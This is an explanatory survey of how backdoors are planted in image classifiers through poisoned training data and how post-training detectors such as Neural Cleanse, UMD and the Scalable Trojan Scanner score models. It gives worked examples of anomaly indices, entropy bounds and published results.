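# Detecting backdoors in trained image classifiers across network architectures and trigger types

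## Backdoored image classifiers and what a detector must do

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might assign a handwritten digit to one of ten numerals, or a photograph of a road sign to "stop" or "speed limit". A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger. The classifier works normally on ordinary pictures, but when a picture has a particular change, called the trigger, it outputs a class the attacker chose.

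Since 2019 researchers have published many methods for detecting backdoors in trained classifiers. Most of them give each classifier a single detection score. But networks differ in design and attackers use many types of trigger, so a score that works well in one set of experiments may be unreliable for another model. Whether one score can work across all these networks and triggers is an open question.

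### From pixels to class probabilities

A picture enters the network as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour channel. The numbers pass through a series of layers. Layer $i$ multiplies the output of the previous layer by a table of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function $\phi$:

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The final layer outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as class probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

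A network's architecture specifies the number, size and type of its layers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, so that one filter responds to an edge or a patch of colour wherever it occurs. A vision transformer, a newer architecture, cuts the picture into squares and computes how each square relates to the others. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the network's predictions match the labels of a large set of example pictures as closely as possible. Because of the random start, two networks with the same architecture and accuracy can have very different weights.

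### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

Training fits a network to the labels in its training data, including wrong ones. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) exploited this in *BadNets*, one of the first studies of backdoors in image classifiers. They used a standard convolutional network for MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Trained on unaltered data, the network classified 99.5% of digits correctly. They copied randomly chosen training images, added a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a target label, and retrained the network on the enlarged set. They repeated this for all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. In the worst case, the network failed to give the target label to 0.09% of images with the added pixel, and its error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

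Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, express poisoned training as the minimising of two sums at once. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(F_\theta(x_i), y_i) \; + \; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}(F_\theta(\hat{x}_j), \hat{y}_j)$$

Here $F_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far a prediction is from its label. The first sum runs over the $n$ ordinary images and the second over the $m$ triggered images with the attacker's labels. When both sums are small, the network classifies ordinary images accurately and gives triggered images the attacker's labels.

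Buyers usually check a model by measuring its accuracy on held-out pictures. Those pictures contain no trigger, so a backdoored model passes. Gu and colleagues backdoored road-sign classifiers, using a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The networks labelled more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, and one did so with 95% confidence on a photograph of a real stickered stop sign near their office. When the sticker was a picture of a bomb, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, but a buyer would have needed an honestly trained network for comparison to notice the drop.

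The attacker ran the training in those experiments, but an attack can succeed with much less control. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knows neither the network nor its training data and can only add a few images to that data. They added 57 faces with a certain pair of purple sunglasses to about 600,000 training images for a face recognition system. The trained system assigned more than 90% of triggered images to the target class, which is the class the attacker wants as output. This percentage is called the attack success rate. Attackers can also tamper with the training code or edit the weights directly.

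Backdoors vary in how reliably they work. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a faint brightness ramp to 20% of the training images of the digit 4, and only 23% of test digits with the trigger were classified as 4. Altering 40% of those training images and using a stronger ramp at test time raised this to 92%. Abad and colleagues trained more than 11,000 backdoored models and found that the size of the trigger mattered more than the share of poisoned images, and that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, resisted poisoning better than three later ones. So a test of detectors that counts every poisoned model as backdoored may include some whose backdoor barely works.

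Backdoors also leave different traces inside different networks. In the digit classifiers, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that responded specifically to the trigger. In the road-sign classifiers they found no such filters, but groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present. A detector that looked for only one of these traces would have missed the other.

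### Types of trigger

Later tests of detectors draw mostly on the following triggers.

- A patch overwrites a small group of pixels, usually in a fixed place, like the bright pixel or the Post-it note.
- A blended pattern covers the whole picture faintly. Chen and colleagues mixed each image $x$ with a pattern $k$, either a Hello Kitty drawing or random noise, as $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$.
- A sinusoidal signal, known as SIG, adds faint stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave across the picture. Barni and colleagues added it only to training images that already belonged to the target class, so every label stayed correct.
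- A warp adds nothing to the picture but shifts its pixels slightly along a smooth, fixed field of displacements. Nguyen and Tran introduced it in *WaNet* (2021).
- An input-dependent trigger comes from a second network that draws a different pattern for each picture. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained the classifier so that one picture's pattern does not work on another picture.
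- A sample-specific trigger is invisible noise that also differs from picture to picture. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, produced it with an encoder that hides the same short text string in every image.
- A reflection trigger overlays a faint second scene, as if the camera had stood behind a window. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, kept all labels correct, altered less than 3.27% of the training images and still reached success rates of at least 75%.
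- A colour filter changes the tone of the whole picture, as photo apps do. The candidates in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) include Instagram's Gotham filter, which turns the image black and white, and Kelvin, which gives it a strong sepia cast.

The differences between triggers that matter most to a detector are how much of the image they change and whether they make the same change every time. Many detectors search for one small change that works on all images, which describes a patch well. A colour filter does not fit this description because, as *TOP* (2021) observes, it makes a large change by any of the usual pixel measures, even though the result looks like an ordinary photograph. Input-dependent and sample-specific triggers do not fit either, since their changes vary from image to image. Li and colleagues reviewed the main defences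 of 2020 and concluded that their success mostly depended on assuming that all poisoned images share one trigger.

Two models with nominally the same trigger type can also differ a good deal in how easy they are to detect, depending on how the attacker trained them. Nguyen and Tran found that networks trained on warped images in the ordinary way had picked up pixel-level artefacts of the warping, and an existing detector caught them. They therefore added training images that were warped by a randomly disturbed field but correctly labelled, which forced the network to rely on the exact warp used as the trigger.

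### Label mappings

An attacker also chooses the source classes, the classes whose images the trigger should affect. The label mapping links each source class to a target class. Some possible mappings for ten digits are as follows.

| Label mapping | Rule | Triggered 3 becomes | Triggered 7 becomes | Triggered 9 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | every digit to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-to-one | only 7 to 1 | 3 (correct) | 1 | 9 (correct) |
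| Several-to-one | 3 and 7 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 (correct) |
| All-to-all | each digit to the next, 9 to 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Arbitrary | 3 to 8, 7 to 2 | 8 | 2 | 9 (correct) |

A one-to-one backdoor is harder to find by search than an all-to-one backdoor. If the defender looks for a change that makes the classifier label every digit as 1, the trigger in the second row does little, because it works only on sevens. The defender has to try each pair of source and target classes separately, which means 90 searches for ten classes and 999,000 for a thousand. Attackers can strictly limit the backdoor to the source class by also putting the trigger on training images from other classes and leaving those labels correct, as described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US government's TrojAI research programme (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

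Early detectors mostly addressed the simplest mapping, all-to-one. *UMD* (2023) introduced a detector for arbitrary mappings and compared it with five earlier ones. All five addressed all-to-one backdoors, two also addressed one-to-one, and none addressed all-to-all.

### The post-training setting

Post-training detection means deciding whether a finished model has a backdoor without access to its training data. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) gives several examples of users in this position: a company that paid an outside firm to do the training, a phone user running an app whose classifier somebody else built, and an institution that depends on an old system whose training data no longer exist. Many developers also download a ready-made network and retrain part of it for their own task, but Gu and colleagues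 showed that this does not reliably remove a backdoor. After they retrained a backdoored network for American traffic signs on Swedish ones, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary pictures and 61.6% on triggered ones.

Which detectors a recipient can use depends on their access to the model. A defender who has the weights can calculate how each output responds to a small change in each pixel, and use this to search for triggers efficiently. A defender who has access only to the outputs can only submit pictures and look at the answers. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* uses this limited access to test for colour filters. It applies each filter on a list to clean pictures and checks whether the predicted class changes. The method depends on the attacker's filter being on the list. Clean models, which are trained without a planted backdoor, also change their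 answer on some filtered pictures, so a single change does not show that a model has a backdoor.

Many detectors also need a few clean, labelled pictures. Xiang and colleagues consider this a mild requirement, since anyone who uses a classifier is likely to have some suitable pictures. For example, a person with a dog-breed classifier trained on one database could use pictures from another. Some detectors need no pictures at all. Others need the defender to train shadow models, which are example networks, some clean and some backdoored. This is much more work.

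Backdoors written into the network definition itself fall outside the problem, because a recipient can find them by reading that definition.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each model a score, and the defender flags the model if its score lies beyond a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that the defender flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that the defender flags. If a higher score means more suspicion, lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. Some false positives occur because a clean model has a natural backdoor, a trigger-like weakness that nobody planted.

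Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve, and the area under it, ROC-AUC, sums up the detector without committing to any one threshold. It has a simple meaning. Take a random backdoored model $B$ and a random clean model $C$, with scores $s(B)$ and $s(C)$. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr[s(B) > s(C)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[s(B) = s(C)]$$

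A value of 1 means that every backdoored model scores above every clean one, and 0.5 is chance. A value well below 0.5 means that clean models tend to score above backdoored ones.

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of a detector's scores. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI adopted it as the main measure after early detectors proved reasonably accurate but gave poor probability estimates. It is a sensible way to compare detectors, but a defender who has to accept or reject a model also needs a threshold, which ROC-AUC does not supply.

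### Three strengths of independence

Authors often describe a detector as independent of architecture and trigger. The phrase can stand for claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that a detector's score can be computed for any model. Some detectors don't satisfy even this, such as those that examine convolutional filters, which a vision transformer may lack. But a score can be computable without being informative. For example, every network has an average weight, but nobody would expect that number to reveal a backdoor by itself.

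A stronger claim is that the score ranks backdoored models above clean ones even for unseen kinds, meaning architectures and triggers that played no part in designing or tuning the detector. ROC-AUC measures this, but the result depends on which models the tester pools together. Suppose a detector gives these invented scores to twelve models:

| Architecture | Clean models | Backdoored models |
|---|---|---|
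| Convolutional network | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 |
| Vision transformer | 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 | 6.0, 7.0, 8.0 |

Within each architecture, every backdoored model scores above every clean one, so the ROC-AUC is 1. Across all twelve models it falls to 0.75, because every clean transformer scores above every backdoored convolutional network. Averaging the two separate results would give 1 and hide this problem.

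The strongest claim is that one fixed threshold works for every architecture and trigger. In the example, a threshold of 1.7 separates the convolutional networks without error but also flags all three clean transformers. A threshold of 5.5 works for the transformers but misses every backdoored convolutional network. Triggers can cause the same problem if patches produce high scores and warps produce scores in the range of clean models. Even where a suitable threshold exists, the defender has to know it before learning which models are backdoored.

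Xiang and colleagues compare the pairs of classes within the model under inspection, using most of the model's own pairs as the standard for the suspicious one, and choose the threshold to fix the false positive rate. Only a test can show whether that rate holds on a new architecture. For someone who has downloaded a single classifier, this is the claim that matters most, because they have no collection of similar models to rank it against.

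## Neural Cleanse: scoring a model by the size of its recovered trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for backdoors by comparing a classifier's classes with one another, so it can be used when the defender has only one classifier. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign every image to that class. It flags the model if one class needs a much smaller patch than the others. Later papers usually compare their own detectors with Neural Cleanse.

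In a clean model, a patch that turns every image into a "cat" has to outweigh the features of all the other classes, which usually takes a large change. If the model has an all-to-one backdoor with "cat" as its target, the attacker's trigger already does the job. Write $\delta_i$ for the size of the smallest change that sends all images to class $i$, and $|T_t|$ for the size of a trigger with target class $t$. Then

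$$\delta_t \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_i$$

The first inequality holds for any trigger that works on all images. The second rests on the assumption that attackers keep their triggers small to avoid notice.

### Recovering a trigger

The search adjusts a pattern $\Delta$, which is a picture of the same size as the input, and a mask $m$, which has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position. Where the mask is 1 the pattern replaces the image, and where it is 0 the image stays as it was:

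$$A(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot \Delta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For a candidate target class $t$ and a set $X$ of clean images, the program looks for

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_{x\in X}\mathcal{L}(F(A(x)),\,t) \;+\; \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term shrinks as the classifier $F$ assigns more of the altered images to class $t$. The second term is the sum of the mask values, so a patch that fully overwrites 16 pixels has size 16. The program adjusts the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that $F$ still assigns more than 99% of the images to class $t$. Searching for an input change that acts as a trigger is called trigger inversion.

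Every search aims for the same success rate, so that rate is of little use in judging the model, and the evidence has to come from the size of the mask. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which covers backdoors in adapted versions of the image-and-text model CLIP, reports that the triggers Neural Cleanse recovered worked on more than 99% of images for both clean and backdoored classes.

### The anomaly index

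The search gives one mask size $s_i$ per class. Neural Cleanse takes their median $\tilde{s}$, measures how far each size lies from it, and takes the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation or MAD. The anomaly index of class $t$ is

$$I_t = \frac{|s_t - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse uses medians because one extreme value barely changes them. It flags a class as a backdoor target if the class's mask is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2.

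Suppose a ten-class model has mask sizes 18, 95, 97, 98, 99, 100, 102, 103, 105 and 110. The median is 99.5 and the MAD is 3. The smallest mask is 81.5 below the median, so its index is 81.5 / 4.45, or about 18.3, and the method flags the model. The mask of 110 has an index of about 2.4, but the method ignores unusually large masks.

If the smallest mask were 88 instead of 18, the median and the MAD would stay the same, and its index would be 11.5 / 4.45, or about 2.6. Neural Cleanse would wrongly flag a clean model with these masks, even though the smallest is only 12% below the median. The other nine masks happen to be so close in size that a modest difference produces a high index.

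The reverse can also happen. If the mask of 18 stays the same but the other nine sizes move ten times as far from the median, so that they run from 54.5 to 204.5, the MAD rises to 30, the index of the smallest mask falls to about 1.8, and the model passes. Dividing by the MAD removes the units, so one threshold might suit different architectures, but it also makes whether one class is flagged depend on how much the other classes' mask sizes vary.

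### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers and their clean counterparts. They made four by poisoning the training data, using a white square covering about 1% of the picture as the trigger. These four classified handwritten digits, 43 kinds of German traffic sign, and the faces of 65 and of 1,283 people. The other two recognised the faces of 2,622 people and came from the designers of an attack that builds its trigger to activate chosen neurons. All six backdoored models had an index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. The results held when the defender had only half of the test images.

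The method also identified the true target class in every backdoored model, but it wrongly marked 23 other classes in the 1,283-face model and one in a 2,622-face model. Wang and colleagues considered this a minor problem because those classes were easier to reach than the rest.

The recovered trigger can differ from the attacker's. In the four poisoned models, it appeared in the right place but was smaller. For example, its size was 12 instead of 16 for the digits and 171 instead of 576 for the 65 faces. In the two neuron-based models, it appeared elsewhere in the image and was less than a sixth of the original size. The score therefore reflects the smallest change that exploits the backdoor, which can help the defender when the attacker's trigger is large.

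### What else changes the score

Neural Cleanse can miss large triggers. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on the traffic signs, the recovered masks grew as well, and beyond 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image the anomaly index fell below the detection threshold. They could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image in the model with 1,283 faces, but only up to 18% in the model with ten digits. They explain that when a model has more classes, it takes a larger patch to move all the other images into a clean class, so a larger trigger is still unusually small by comparison.

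The number of classes also affects the threshold. With two classes, the index is useless because both sizes are equally far from their median. However small one mask is, the index is always 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) therefore scores each class separately. It finds a minimal change that makes the model misclassify one image, then estimates the probability that the same change also works on another image of that class.

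False alarms become more likely as the number of classes grows. If a clean model's mask sizes were independent and normally distributed, each class would have a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the median. At least one class would do so in about 21% of ten-class models and 63% of 43-class models. Real mask sizes may not meet these assumptions, and the clean 1,283-face model scored below 2. But the 95% confidence that Wang and colleagues attach to the threshold doesn't apply to a search across many classes.

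The label mapping affects detection even more. An outlier test works only if most classes are normal, but an attacker can give many classes their own triggers. In the traffic-sign model, detection became very difficult once more than eight of the 43 classes were targets. The search still recovered the correct triggers, and their masks were smaller than those of the untouched classes, but too many masks were small for them to count as outliers. A one-to-one backdoor can also go undetected, because a search over images from all classes may find no unusually small mask for its target.

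Neural Cleanse is also slow, because it runs a separate search for each class. At 14.6 seconds per class, the 1,283-face model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and a full analysis of the largest models could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping all the searches early and finishing only those for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones. The Scalable Trojan Scanner, described in the next section, avoids the class-by-class search and uses an entropy score instead.

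### Searching pair by pair

Wang and colleagues suggested handling source-specific backdoors by searching each pair of source and target classes, but tried this only on one digit classifier. Xiang and colleagues developed this into a full detector. For each source class $s$ and target class $t$, it searches for a small change $v$ to the pixels that makes the model classify at least 80% of the images of class $s$ as $t$. The search starts at $v = 0$ and stops as soon as it reaches 80%.

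A model with $K$ classes yields $K(K-1)$ sizes. The detector takes the reciprocal of each, so that a small trigger becomes a large number, and sets aside the $K-1$ largest because they may come from the backdoor. It then fits a Gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, to the rest, allowing for the fact that the top values are missing. If $G$ is the fitted probability of a value up to a given size, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reciprocal, the score is

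$$p = 1 - G(r_{\max})^{K(K-1)}$$

This is the probability that a clean model would produce at least one value this extreme among all its pairs. The detector flags a model if $p$ is below 0.05. Unlike a fixed index cutoff of 2, the formula accounts for the number of comparisons. The top values also have to be left out of the fit, because the detector missed about half of the backdoored models when Xiang and colleagues fitted the curve to all the pairs.

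One comparison of Neural Cleanse with the pairwise detector used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It tested 25 clean networks and 25 networks for each of three kinds of backdoor. Neural Cleanse in its default form caught all 25 networks whose faint, image-wide trigger worked on nine source classes. It caught four when the same kind of trigger had one source class, and nine when the trigger was a change to four pixels. It also flagged four of the clean networks. The pairwise detector caught 25, 23 and 23 of the backdoored networks, in the same order, and flagged no clean network. For the image-wide trigger with one source class, no threshold could have fully separated the clean networks from the backdoored ones, because their Neural Cleanse scores overlapped.

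Pairwise search runs more searches, but each one uses images from only one class. With the same number of images per class, the number of gradient calculations grows with $K(K-1)$ for both methods. In this experiment, the pairwise detector was faster, taking 698 seconds per model compared with 912.

The method's statistical test assumes a single target class, and the method is designed for triggers too faint for people to see. It worked on patches that replace pixels only when Xiang and colleagues moved the search from the image to an internal layer of the network. For visible objects, *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2020) replaced size with the largest share of images that a recovered pattern can cause the network to misclassify. The paper also points out that an all-to-all attack on $K$ classes amounts to $K$ one-to-one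 attacks that share a trigger.

### UMD and arbitrary label mappings

*UMD* uses this shared trigger to find backdoors with any label mapping. Suppose an attacker maps 3 to 8 and 7 to 2. A trigger recovered from the pair (3, 8) should also make the model classify sevens as twos. There is no particular reason to expect this of a natural backdoor that makes the model classify threes as eights.

The method starts with pairwise inversion. For two pairs $a$ and $b$, it then measures the transferability $T_{ab}$, which is the share of images from the source class of $b$ that the model assigns to the target class of $b$ when they carry the trigger recovered for $a$. Next it builds up a group of pairs whose triggers transfer well within the group and poorly outside it, using each source class at most once. Every model yields such a group, including clean ones, so a final test compares sizes. With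 $z$ for the size of a recovered trigger, the score is

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{median}_{\text{group}}(1/z) - \operatorname{median}_{\text{rest}}(1/z)}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}_{\text{rest}}}$$

The threshold rises with the number $N$ of pairs outside the group. For an intended false positive rate of 5%, it is $\Phi^{-1}(0.95^{1/N})$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The threshold is about 3.2 for a ten-class model with about 90 pairs, and about 4.0 for a 43-class model with about 1,800. Even with this correction, the clean model in the worked example would still have been flagged, because its index was 2.59 and the threshold for ten comparisons is 2.57.

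The grouping step does much of the work. When the researchers left it out and tested all the pair sizes directly, they flagged every one of ten clean CIFAR-10 networks. With grouping they flagged one. Their results on CIFAR-10 show how strongly the other two detectors depend on the label mapping:

| Share of correct verdicts | Neural Cleanse | Pairwise detector | UMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean models | 60% | 70% | 90% |
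| All-to-one | 55% | 55% | 90% |
| Two class pairs | 20% | 40% | 90% |
| Five class pairs | 20% | 35% | 95% |
| Eight class pairs | 30% | 30% | 85% |
| All ten classes, shuffled | 30% | 45% | 95% |

UMD clearly outperformed both methods on attacks with more than one target class, on the German traffic signs and on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. K-Arm, another trigger-inversion method, came closest, averaging 77% on Imagenette over all attacks, compared with 85% for UMD. Unlike UMD, K-Arm needed labelled clean and backdoored models to set its threshold.

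This is good evidence that a detector can handle arbitrary mappings, but weaker evidence that it works regardless of trigger and architecture. The tests used only one architecture per dataset. UMD ran one search for faint additive patterns and another for patches, and flagged a model if either search gave an alarm, which can by itself raise a 5% false positive rate towards 10%. The observed rate was 10% on two datasets and 20% on the third, with ten clean models in each. For blended patterns and warps, the researchers switched to a search in an internal layer. UMD detected only six of ten models in which the attacker left all training labels correct. Checking a model took about 0.3 hours on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 hours on the traffic signs.

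### Discounting a class's own features

All these scores still rely on the backdoor standing out from ordinary differences between classes. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) describes two ways this fails. A class with very distinctive features can look suspicious in a clean model or hide the real target in a backdoored one, and a weakly trained backdoor may not stand out.

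Their remedy is to stop the search from using a class's normal features. In a simple linear classifier, the weights of a clean class are a combination of its training images, so an input orthogonal to all of those images scores zero for that class. The target class can still score above zero, because its weights also contain part of the trigger.

For a neural network, Yang and colleagues use a few clean images to learn which internal features identify each class, then add a penalty to the search when a triggered image has similar features. The penalty works with Neural Cleanse or the pairwise detector without other changes. They report better detection on CIFAR-10, the traffic signs and TinyImageNet, a larger set of everyday photographs. The exact zero holds only in the linear case, because in a network the penalty discourages normal features but doesn't rule them out. The defender also has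 to choose the penalty's weight.

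## The Scalable Trojan Scanner: an entropy score with a calculated threshold

Neural Cleanse compares each class with the model's other classes, so its result depends on how much those other classes vary. *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (Harikumar, Le and colleagues, 2020) introduced a detector that doesn't use this comparison, the Scalable Trojan Scanner (STS). STS searches for a single patch that makes the classifier assign every image to the same class, whichever class that is. It flags the model if the entropy of the predicted classes is below a threshold, which the defender can calculate in advance from the number of classes and an assumed attack success rate.

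Harikumar and colleagues describe the score as interpretable and universal across networks and patch types. If that is right, someone could check a single downloaded classifier without comparing it to other models.

### One search for all classes

STS alters images in the same way as Neural Cleanse, with a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that sets the opacity of each pixel. Write $A(x)$ for the altered image and $F(A(x))$ for the classifier's full list of class probabilities, called the prediction vector. Given $N$ clean images, the program looks for

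$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k\neq j}\lVert F(A(x_j)) - F(A(x_k))\rVert_2 \;+\; \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

Each term in the double sum is the distance between the prediction vectors of two altered images. The sum is zero when the classifier gives all the altered images identical probabilities. The last term penalises total opacity.

This formula doesn't include a target class, so the search doesn't have to try each class in turn. If an attacker has planted a trigger for "horse", the search can find it because that trigger pulls all the prediction vectors towards "horse".

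The search needs a limit on the size of the patch, because an opaque patch covering the whole picture would make all the images identical, and any classifier would then give them identical predictions. STS confines the patch to a square no larger than the biggest trigger an attacker could plausibly hide, and the opacity penalty makes unneeded pixels transparent. Harikumar and colleagues also considered running a separate search for each possible size. They expected this to be more accurate but chose the penalty because it needs only one search.

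Colours and opacities must stay between 0 and 1, but the optimiser works best with unrestricted numbers. The program therefore adjusts an unrestricted number $z'$ and computes each colour or opacity as $z = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh z' + 1)$, which always lies in that range.

The images need no labels, so a defender can collect many of them. This helps because a patch is less likely to make the classifier put a large and varied set of images in the same class by accident.

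STS took about two hours to scan ten backdoored traffic-sign models, compared with more than nine hours for Neural Cleanse. STS ran one search per model, which took about 12 minutes, while Neural Cleanse ran one for each of the 43 classes, at about 75 seconds each. One STS search therefore took as long as nine or ten Neural Cleanse searches. The time saved should grow with the number of classes, but at these speeds STS would save almost no time on a ten-class model.

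*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) reduces computation in another way. It keeps the classes separate but spends most of the search time on the promising ones, using a method for choosing among many uncertain options.

### The entropy of the predictions

After the search, STS puts the recovered patch on all the images and counts the predicted classes. If a share $p_i$ of the images goes to class $i$, the score is the entropy of these shares, in bits:

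$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A low entropy suggests a backdoor. The entropy is zero if all the images go to one class and highest, at $\log_2 C$, if they are spread evenly over all $C$ classes. This maximum is 3.32 bits for ten classes and 5.43 bits for 43.

A score of $H$ bits is the entropy of $2^H$ equally common classes, so 3 bits corresponds to eight classes and 0.1 bits to about 1.07. The defender can also look at the recovered patch and see which class it leads to.

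The score does not use the patch's size, colour or position, and an entropy near zero means the same thing for any classifier. The claim that the score is universal is based on these two properties.

### The lemma and its proof

To set a threshold, Harikumar and colleagues ask how high the entropy can be when a trigger works. Suppose the trigger sends at least a share $1-\delta$ of the images to the target class, where $\delta$ is small. Their lemma is

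$$H \le -(1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta) - \delta\log_2\frac{\delta}{C-1}$$

Their proof is the observation that entropy is highest when exactly $1-\delta$ of the images reach the target class and the rest are split equally among the other $C-1$ classes. This can be shown in full as follows. Let $q$ be the share of images that miss the target class. The entropy is the uncertainty about whether an image misses, plus the uncertainty about where the missing images go:

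$$H = h(q) + q\,H_{\text{rest}}, \qquad h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

$H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the missing images over the other $C-1$ classes, so it is at most $\log_2(C-1)$. Therefore

$$H \le h(q) + q\log_2(C-1)$$

The slope of the right-hand side is $\log_2\frac{(1-q)(C-1)}{q}$, which is positive when $q$ is below $(C-1)/C$. Since $q$ is at most $\delta$, the right-hand side is largest at $q=\delta$, where it equals the bound in the lemma.

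Suppose a defender puts a trigger on 900 images and a ten-class model labels 891 of them "horse" and one as each of the other nine classes. The trigger has succeeded on 99% of the images, and the misses are spread as evenly as possible. The entropy is $0.99 \times 0.0145 + 9 \times \tfrac{1}{900} \times 9.81$, or about 0.1125 bits, which is the threshold STS uses for ten classes. For 43 classes, it uses 0.1347 bits.

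The bound depends strongly on the assumed success rate:

| Assumed attack success rate | Bound for 10 classes (bits) | Bound for 43 classes (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1125 | 0.1347 |
| 95% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 2.58 | 3.70 |

A defender who assumes a 99% attack success rate may miss a backdoor that works 90% of the time, because its entropy can be as high as 0.79. Assuming a lower rate catches weaker backdoors but raises the risk of flagging clean models. With the formula, the defender doesn't need a collection of reference models but still has to guess how well the attack works.

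The bound also applies only to a patch that works this well, and STS has to find one. If its search returns a poor patch, a backdoored model can score above the bound. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse, which uses a similar search, can get stuck on poor solutions and miss the patch attacks it was designed to find.

### Results on 200 small networks

Harikumar and colleagues tested STS on a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten classes. For each dataset they trained 50 clean networks and 50 backdoored ones. The triggers were squares of random colours, and the backdoored networks learned to respond to them anywhere in the picture. There were ten networks for each of five kinds of trigger: opaque squares of 2 × 2, 4 × 4, 6 × 6 and 8 × 8 pixels, and a 2 × 2 square with an opacity of 0.8. The pictures measured 32 ×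 32 pixels, so the largest trigger covered about 6% of the area.

The researchers put the trigger on 10% of the training images. The target class was the stop sign for all the traffic-sign backdoors and "horse" for all the CIFAR-10 backdoors. The average attack success rate was 99.97% for the traffic signs and 99.76% for CIFAR-10. The backdoors lowered average accuracy on ordinary images from 92.7% to 92.1% for the traffic signs and from 67.1% to 65.3% for CIFAR-10. The defender worked with images that the attacker had not used.

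The experiment compared STS with Neural Cleanse, which flags a model when its anomaly index is above 2. The results use the F1 score, $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where $TP$ is the number of backdoored models flagged, $FP$ is the number of clean models flagged and $FN$ is the number of backdoored models missed. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector and dataset | Clean models | Backdoored models | Threshold | F1 |
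|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS, traffic signs | 4.85 to 5.04 | 0 to 0.011 | 0.1347 | 1.0 |
| STS, CIFAR-10 | 2.55 to 3.32 | 0 to 0.01 | 0.1125 | 1.0 |
| Neural Cleanse, traffic signs | 0.73 to 23.30 | 11.64 to 71.08 | 2 | 0.68 |
| Neural Cleanse, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 to 2.56 | 22.98 to 244.94 | 2 | 0.96 |

Neural Cleanse flagged every backdoored model, the lowest of which had an index of 11.64, so all its errors were false alarms. Its F1 of 0.68 on traffic signs means it flagged about 47 of the 50 clean models, and its F1 of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 means it flagged four of 50. On CIFAR-10 its threshold was too low, and any value between 2.56 and 22.98 would have given a perfect result. On traffic signs the index ranges of clean and backdoored models overlap, so no threshold could have separated them fully, and STS had a real advantage there.

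STS's entropy scores for clean and backdoored models were so far apart that any threshold between 0.011 and 2.55 would have worked on both datasets. The experiment therefore hardly tests the calculated thresholds. The assumed success rate was also correct by design, because the researchers required their attacks to succeed at least 99% of the time.

All 200 models had the same small architecture, with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. All the triggers were square patches, and all the backdoors were all-to-one. Harikumar and colleagues varied the size, colours and opacity of the patch, but they did not test other architectures or other types of trigger, such as warps or colour filters. They argued for universality only from the form of the score.

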